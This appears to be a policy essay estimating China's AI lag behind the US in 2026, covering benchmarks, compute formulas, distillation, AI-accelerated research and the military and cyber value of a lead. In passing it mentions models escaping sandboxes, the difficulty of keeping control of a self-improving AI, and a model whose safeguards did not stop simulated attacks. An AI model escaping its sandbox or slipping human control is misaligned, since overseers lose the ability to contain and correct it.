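On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. It immediately took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was then five weeks old. Under Arena's formula, voters would choose K3's work over Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time.

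The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a gap of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap*. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work.

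The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) replied in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by calculating the lag on two indexes. One was the ECI, and the other, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The blogger first compared K3 with the American models closest to it in score, then measured the distance between the two countries' trend lines. Zvi Mowshowitz gave his own overall judgement in *On Kimi K3*.

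| Basis of the estimate | K3's lag in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fedasiuk's judgement | Weeks |
| Artificial Analysis index, closest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, closest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Mowshowitz's judgement | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |

The decimals are more precise than the data allow. scaling01 estimated K3's ECI score as 155.5 from a handful of early results, with a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scale, the lower end matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the upper end matches GPT-5.5, from April 2026. K3's lag on the ECI could therefore have been anywhere from about three to seven months.

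A trend line smooths out single strong releases, which can put a country briefly ahead of its usual path. This is useful if K3 was a lucky outlier, but misleading if it marked the start of faster Chinese progress. scaling01 doubted that K3's size alone would break the trend, because earlier breaks had nothing to do with model size. Mowshowitz thought the lag was shorter than before, "but the months are denser now".

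Moonshot's choice of benchmarks helps explain the excitement. It published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 19. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics in the full set. When Epoch AI gave K3 the hardest problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, the model solved about 39 percent, according to The Decoder, while some American models came close to 90 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 also fell well short of the best American models in cyber tests.

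However, K3 did well on at least one private test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks it second on a benchmark of realistic office work whose tasks are entirely private, with a score of 1,543 against Fable 5's 1,574. K3 is unlikely to have been trained on those tasks, so its strength in this kind of work was probably real. But it took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

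K3 also weakened the argument that China keeps up only through distillation. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said distillation could not explain the model's performance, and Chan agreed, according to Flanders-China. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI has long blamed distillation for China's progress. Mowshowitz still considered K3 "somewhat distilled", which is compatible with Ball's claim.

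China had thus caught up, as claimed, in some commercially important work, such as building websites and preparing office documents, but it still trailed in the hardest mathematics and in overall ability as measured by the broader indexes. Parity in commercial work may matter more to a company choosing a model, but the remaining gap matters more to a government worried about scientific or military surprises.

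### The lag looking forward

All these figures are backward-looking, in that they measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. A government that hopes to catch up needs to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long China will take to reach the present American level.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both countries advance at the same speed. Suppose the gap is G points, the leader gains L points a year and the follower gains F. The backward-looking lag is then G/L years and the forward-looking lag is G/F. In scaling01's estimates, Anthropic has been gaining about 18 ECI points a year and Moonshot about 14. With a gap of eight points, Moonshot would be just over five months behind looking backward but almost seven months behind looking forward. The forward-looking figure is also less certain, because it depends on how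 fast the follower will improve.

Unreleased models make a bigger difference. The measurements so far mostly cover the best public models, but in April Anthropic gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Anthropic's staff had had access to a version since February. scaling01 estimated Mythos's ECI score at 161, well above K3's 155.5. Counting Mythos hardly changes K3's lag, measured from when American models first reached its level, because weaker American models had done so by about February. But it raises the level China has to reach to catch up.

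The blogger projects that Moonshot will match Mythos Preview in late December 2026 and Z.ai about a week later, both almost nine months after that model's launch. The trend for China as a whole points to March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a range from just under nine months to more than 14. These figures may be too low, because American companies probably had other strong models in-house. But Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders cannot compare the two. The projection for Z.ai already looks optimistic, since the company has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

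CAISI's latest overall measurement, from July, put GLM-5.2 about six months behind. Six months remains a reasonable central figure for the backward-looking lag in mid-2026, with a plausible range of four to eight months. Both countries have released newer models since. The newest estimate is a forecast from late November. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and the crackdown on distillation take effect. A nine-month lag would be roughly the same as CAISI's May estimate and well below the widest gap Epoch AI has recorded, which is 14 months.

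## How a shortage of compute becomes a lag

Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, yet the best Chinese models are only about six months behind the American ones. AI advances so quickly that even a severe shortage of compute sets a follower back by months rather than decades, and the follower can make up some of that time by learning from the leader.

### What compute buys

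AI companies use compute to train models, serve users and do experiments, smaller runs that let researchers test changes to a model's design or training. Revenue from users pays for more chips.

A company short of compute has to cut back on at least one of these. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

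The damage from cutting back on experiments is the least visible. Experiments produce better algorithms, and an algorithm that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Researchers therefore often use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, both use the same algorithms, and the ratio between them stays constant. The leader's effective compute grows g-fold each year, so t years ago it was smaller than today's by a factor of g^t. The follower's effective compute is smaller by a factor of k. The follower is therefore where the leader was when g^t = k, which gives

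lag in years = ln k / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Anthropic expects an elevenfold American advantage if Washington tightens its export controls, so k = 11. The growth factor g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of efficiency growth, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. Using the lower figure for efficiency, g = 4 × 3 = 12, and the lag is ln 11 / ln 12, or about 0.96 years.

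The lag depends on the logarithm of k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. With g = 12, a doubling adds 3.3 months, whether the leader's advantage goes from twofold to fourfold or from twentyfold to fortyfold. Export controls strict enough to halve China's compute would therefore gain the United States a little over three months.

Anthropic argues that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The formula requires a twelvefold advantage in compute for a 12-month lead and a 144-fold advantage for a 24-month lead. An elevenfold advantage would give a lead of just under 12 months, so a lead near 24 months would have to come from something other than the number of chips.

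### How sensitive the result is

Estimates of g vary widely, mostly because algorithmic progress is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and efficiency twofold to sixfold, which puts g between 10 and 30. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of ninefold a year for efficiency at the frontier, with a range of threefold to fortyfold. With fivefold growth in compute, the central estimate gives g = 45. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds efficiency gains of only 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.

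Estimates of k vary even more. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. If Nvidia could sell its H200 to China without restriction, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending partly on how many chips China wanted.

| Leader's compute advantage (k) | Lag if g = 10 | g = 12 | g = 30 | g = 45 |
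|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 6.7 | 10 months | 9 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 11 | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 21 | 16 months | 15 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 49 | 20 months | 19 months | 14 months | 12 months |

If the leader has 11 times the effective compute, the lag is between eight and 12 months across these growth rates.

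### What the formula leaves out

China's measured lag of about six months is shorter than most of the figures in the table. With g = 12, a six-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of about 3.5-fold. If the actual gap is elevenfold, Chinese developers are doing as well as the formula would predict with three times as much compute as they have.

Part of the explanation is that an elevenfold gap is probably too high an estimate for now. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The formula gives a lag of just over nine months for that sevenfold gap. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

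National totals are a poor guide to training budgets, because several American companies share the American total and use much of it to serve customers. If the leader used a third of its compute for training and the follower two-thirds, an elevenfold advantage in total compute would be only 5.5-fold in training. But the follower would run fewer experiments and earn less revenue, which would set it back later.

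The assumption that both sides benefit equally from the same algorithms errs in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped smaller ones. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

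Their largest models had only about 29 million weights, so applying the result to frontier models requires extrapolating a long way. The effect on an elevenfold gap may also be modest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If the benefit rose evenly between the two, a leader with 11 times the compute would gain about 1.3 times as much from the method, which would lengthen the lag by a little over a month.

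### How ideas reach followers

The United States cannot keep most of its algorithms to itself. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, calls this "idea fluidity". He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI companies and universities publish their methods in similar detail, and the chips needed to use them are sold around the world. Dotterrer probably underrates the controls on the best chips, but he is right that followers can get published methods almost for free.

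Releasing a model's weights lets other developers examine the finished model and build on it. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, programmers released adapted versions within weeks. Today the best open-weight models are Chinese, so they spread ideas more among Chinese developers than from the United States to China. This still shortens China's lag, because companies that share their results do not each have to spend scarce compute on the same failed experiments.

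Staff take know-how with them when they change jobs. In the American industry this spreads knowledge "at high cost and slowly", according to *High stakes for nations in the great AI race*, while Chinese companies poach one another's employees freely. Movement between the two countries probably matters less than it used to. Dotterrer cites figures showing that researchers move abroad less than before, and an analysis that found almost half of the roughly 200 people behind DeepSeek's R1 model had studied only in China.

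A follower can use espionage to get what companies do not publish. Stolen weights give it one model, which will be out of date within a year. Stolen training methods would be useful for longer, because the follower can apply them to every later model. By the formula, a set of secret methods that triples efficiency would shorten the lag by more than five months. Outsiders cannot tell how much of China's progress comes from such theft.

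### What distillation can and cannot explain

Good answers to hard problems make valuable training data, but they take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to write them or generate and check many attempts. A follower that takes its answers from a stronger model avoids most of this work. The follower still needs a capable model of its own to start from and enough compute to train it further.

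On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Anthropic describes networks of thousands of fraudulent accounts that collect its models' answers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Both companies lose business to cheaper Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

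Sources disagree on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In the November 2026 Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, an unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

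The formula implies that a sevenfold to elevenfold gap in compute should put China nine to 12 months behind, but it is about six months behind. Distillation, rented chips, smuggled chips and China's own inventions together explain the difference of roughly three to six months. Distillation could account for more than that if Chinese methods are otherwise worse than American ones, because it would then be making up for a larger gap.

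Distillation can keep a follower close behind the leader, but it is unlikely to put the follower in front, because the follower can copy only what a model it has access to can already do. It also needs time to collect that model's answers and train on them.

### Why catching up takes less compute than leading

A follower knows that a given level of ability is possible and often roughly how the leader reached it, so it can skip approaches that failed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DeepSeek, which seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months while using less compute for training.

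*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate is based on models that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any model before them. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023, found a fall of about threefold a year.

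If a follower's compute also grows fourfold a year, its effective compute for catching up grows 64-fold to 240-fold a year at MIRI's rates. With an elevenfold gap, the formula gives a lag of five to seven months, close to the measured one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the low-compute models in such a sample may themselves have been distilled. But it suggests that threefold is too low for a developer that is copying rather than inventing.

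### What could lengthen the lag

Leading companies can slow their followers by releasing less. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, Chinese developers could not openly buy access to distil its answers or study how it behaved. Anthropic writes that Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, which would make it harder for them to learn from one another.

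Rising costs could have a larger effect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Bogaart and colleagues say the world's AI computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a Chinese developer's compute grew only at that rate, a leader whose compute grew fourfold would increase its advantage 1.6-fold every year, and the lag would lengthen by a little over two months a year.

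Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance in maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A country can therefore get last year's abilities for much less money, but to lead it has to spend several times more each year.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most serious threat to followers is that leading companies now use their best models to develop the next ones. The best outside evidence of how much this helps is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models.

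METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

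METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

These numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The tests cover tasks with clear answers, and many have become too easy to separate the best models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no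 change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the amount of research. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, doubling the pace means it must grow 144-fold (12 × 12). Training compute still grows only fourfold, so algorithms have to become 36 times more efficient in a year instead of three. Using similar reasoning, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's researchers must be working as if they were about ten times faster. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but the company's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

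If the leader doubles its speed, the measured lag can stay the same while the real gap doubles. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind when the American leader starts to move twice as fast, and they continue at the old pace. Eight months later they reach the level the leader had when it sped up, so the measured lag is still eight months. But in those eight months the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in sixteen. The forward-looking lag, which is the time Chinese developers would need to reach the leader's current level at their own pace, has therefore grown from eight months to sixteen.

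If Chinese developers double their speed too, the gap in ability stays the same and the lag falls to four months. Public models have so far been closer to this case. The gap on Epoch AI's index held steady while the frontier sped up last winter, so Chinese developers must have sped up as well, whether through their own use of AI or by learning from American models.

### Whether leads compound or leak away

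Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute compounds. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models then help build their successors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

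SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* instead describes a gap between open and closed models that has widened and narrowed in cycles since the early days of language models. One company makes an advance, such as models that reason at length, and pulls ahead. Others then work out what it did and narrow the gap, because "nothing stays secret forever".

Both forces can operate at once, and what matters is which is stronger. Let G be the gap, measured in months of progress at the old pace. Its rate of change is roughly

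dG/dt = s + (a − b)G,

where s is what the leader gains each year simply from having more compute, a is how strongly its lead speeds up its own research, and b is how quickly the follower copies what it lacks. If b is larger than a, the gap settles at s / (b − a). If a is larger, the gap grows faster and faster.

This can change suddenly. In an invented example with s = 6, b = 1.5 and a = 0.5, the gap settles at six months. If AI research raises a to 1.25, the gap settles at 24 months, and if a reaches 1.5, it never settles. A long record of stable gaps is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a could rise a good deal before followers fell far behind.

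The record so far suggests that leakage keeps the lag from growing. China's lag has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023, despite the controls and a large shortage of chips. But people did most of the research in those years, and companies usually released their best models soon after finishing them. If a company keeps its best models internal and uses them to do much of the research, rivals have less to copy, and a rival that learns a secret after six months has missed more progress than it would have before.

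Cotra points out that compounding slows as researchers use up the easier ideas, because each further gain takes more work. AI then has to help them more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. Followers also have AI to help them copy, though it is older than the leader's.

If leads were already compounding strongly, Anthropic should also be pulling away from its American rivals. METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers could be a sign of this, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

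## What a year's lead is worth in military and cyber power

A growing lead in AI would matter most if the leader could turn it into military dominance. Strategists call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. The definition in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the ability to neutralise any adversary quickly, with little or no loss to oneself. Even if a year's lead brought much less than this, it could still decide a battle or let the leader break into a rival's computer networks.

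### From faster research to military dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term well known in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a project that built a superintelligent machine only months before its rivals might have time to stop them from catching up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

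Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, the leading country could run billions of automated ones day and night. He then supposes that the leader applies this research to weapons and makes a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example of what such a lead could do is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

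Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. If a century of progress took a decade, a lead of two or three years would match the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years, and China's present lag of about six months would equal five years at the old pace. But if weapons technology advanced only twice as fast as before, the speedup METR estimates for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, matching that gap would require a lead of 10 to 15 years. The coalition had also built its weapons and trained its crews before the war began, whereas a lead in research produces only designs at first.

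The last step is defeating a rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to disable the weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned Bostrom's version in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces even if AI made it 1,000 times as productive. A company that spends as much as Anthropic does now would need about one-fortieth of that boost to reach the same size. Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in ability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the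 world, but without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Writers on this subject also often cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* quotes a report that compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors. A few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire, but they had many local allies and carried diseases to which the Aztecs had no immunity.

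### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the last step. He notes that nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. This would not change if AI made the American economy several times larger.

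To escape this situation, the leader would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed practically every enemy weapon. Suppose the enemy has 100 weapons in separate places, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of destroying all 100. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each. Fearon adds that nobody can test such an attack in advance, so a president could not check an AI system's estimate of success.

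In reality the chances are not independent, because one breakthrough in sensors could expose every submarine at once. Fearon argues that the defender would respond. It could deploy more decoys, isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks, or move missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. It could also use weapons that missile defences do not stop, such as Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia has developed, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon admits that he has no countermeasure to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's most serious problems.

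Some of these responses would take a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class submarine, which American shipyards began in 2020 and plan to finish in 2031. If AI found new weaknesses every year, shipbuilders could not keep up. But decoys and new patrol routes take much less time, and the attacker has to build hardware too, including Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors. The defender also has the easier task, since it needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate.

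Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less certain than Fearon that deterrence would hold. They note that nuclear weapons are hard to hack because they rely on old, simple technology and are not connected to networks. But they worry that frightened governments might try to protect their weapons in dangerous ways, such as giving more officers the authority to launch or building a "dead hand" system that fires automatically if the leadership stops sending signals. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

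Fearon argues persuasively that a one-year lead would not give a sane leader enough confidence to attack a large, well-hidden arsenal. His argument is less reassuring about the years when governments would be rushing to rebuild their deterrents.

### How espionage shortens a lead

A rival could also steal the leader's AI. Aschenbrenner himself thinks American companies protect their secrets so badly that China could take the algorithms, or even a finished model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes the same point as an argument against racing. They rated AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five protects against top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They thought reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

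A country short of chips could run far fewer copies of a stolen automated researcher than the leader could, so theft would reduce the leader's advantage in research without removing it. Theft would help the country more in hacking, where a single copy can do serious damage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any single step in AI ability would be decisive. A country might dominate its rivals if its models were 15 steps ahead, but not if they were one step ahead. Building such a lead takes time, which gives rivals more chances to steal from the leader or sabotage its data centres. The leader would also have to keep control of its own systems, which would be harder if an AI improved itself very quickly.

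### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, though it rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. With that lead, China would have no equivalent of America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, democracies would set international rules for AI, repair weaknesses in their networks and negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position. Anthropic also argues that a comfortable lead would let developers be more cautious.

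The military part of this case depends on speed. Anthropic writes that when a new model is better at targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the regime that controls it can deploy that ability "in weeks, not years".

Experience with armed forces mostly suggests otherwise. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported in 2026 that they take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told it that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure computers, clear rules on who is responsible, and connections to older equipment not designed for AI. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or into equipment that has to work after an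 enemy cuts the connection. An American army project to develop AI that works without a connection began only in March and is at an early stage. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller assumes that armed forces and economies will need more than a few years to integrate artificial general intelligence after it arrives.

Politics can cause further delay, and can even keep a country's best model from its own armed forces. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the American government's classified networks, under a $200 million contract signed in July 2025. It then refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

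The Cipher Brief concludes that a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless" in military terms. This does not follow from slow adoption alone. If both countries take three years to field a new ability, the leader still has it first, by the full length of its lead. More generally,

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time.

A country fields a new ability a month sooner whether it saves that month in research or in adoption. Suppose the United States is six months ahead in models but needs 36 months to field a new ability, while China needs 24. China would then field it six months before the United States. If the US lead in models were 12 months, the two countries would field it at the same time, and if it were 24 months, the United States would field it a year earlier.

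Anthropic accepts that China could overcome a deficit in model intelligence by adopting AI faster and more effectively. Nobody has published good figures for how long China's armed forces take to adopt AI. Anthropic points out that they already buy DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles, but these purchases do not show that the systems work in combat.

"Weeks" is more plausible for software that runs on existing networks. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the American armed forces already use AI operationally for intelligence and planning. The first installation of such a system would still be slow, but replacing the model inside a working system could be quick if the rules do not require officials to recertify the whole system.

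### Cyber power as a test case

Hacking is a good test of what a lead is worth, because a new model can find or exploit software flaws without anyone first building factories or training troops. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release as part of Project Glasswing, an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access, meaning that defenders get a powerful tool before attackers do.

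Outside tests supported Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June review of the public evidence, found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit known flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding new flaws was less clear, because the companies in Project Glasswing had also started spending much more on the search. Sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed. Anthropic's lead over its nearest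 American competitor was therefore short, at least on those tests.

China was further behind. In July UK AISI and CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the leading American models, whose safeguards they had switched off to measure full ability. One test had 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

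| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The first result is fairly solid, because a score of zero in 41 would be unlikely if K3 could achieve arbitrary code execution on more than about 7 percent of such tasks. One success in ten attempts is much weaker evidence, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network was also an easy target, with no active defenders, no alarms that mattered and a deliberately built route to the goal.

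Even so, the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within two weeks of launch. A lag of several months therefore made a large difference against difficult targets and a smaller one against easy targets. AISI's results on 70 narrower cyber tasks fit this pattern. The best open-weight models were only four to five months behind on those tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

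### What defenders gained from the interval

Moonshot's K3 appeared 100 days after Mythos Preview but could not match the leading models. scaling01 projects that Moonshot will need almost nine months to match Mythos Preview in overall ability.

Defenders used this time to repair software. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October, which is more than 20,000 a month.

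Verified flaws still have to be repaired, and a repair protects only the users who install it. The total also does not show how many flaws defenders would have found by spending the same money on older models. Anthropic sells Mythos, so it has a reason to stress both the danger and the benefits. The Firefox figure is more useful than the larger total because it counts bugs that programmers fixed.

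For six months most security teams had no access to Mythos. In October Anthropic widened a programme for vetted professionals, which now offers three levels of access, but its generally available models still block most cyber work (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In November it released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). When Chinese developers match Mythos Preview, defenders with access will already have spent months searching for flaws with stronger models.

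The lead gave defenders time to repair flaws only because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. Much of the benefit also reached people outside the United States, since a repaired browser is safer for its Chinese users too. A government that got such a model first could instead keep the flaws secret and use them against its rivals. Anthropic warns that China might have used flaws this way against American infrastructure if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, but the US government could also do this to its rivals.

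### Where being first pays and where numbers count

A country benefits from being first if it can use a new ability before its rival matches or adapts to it. This is easiest with software and much harder with weapons needed in large numbers.

| Military use | What a one-year lead is worth | What else decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | A lot, until defenders repair them | Access to targets, speed of repair |
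| Intelligence analysis and planning | A fair amount | Good data, secure networks |
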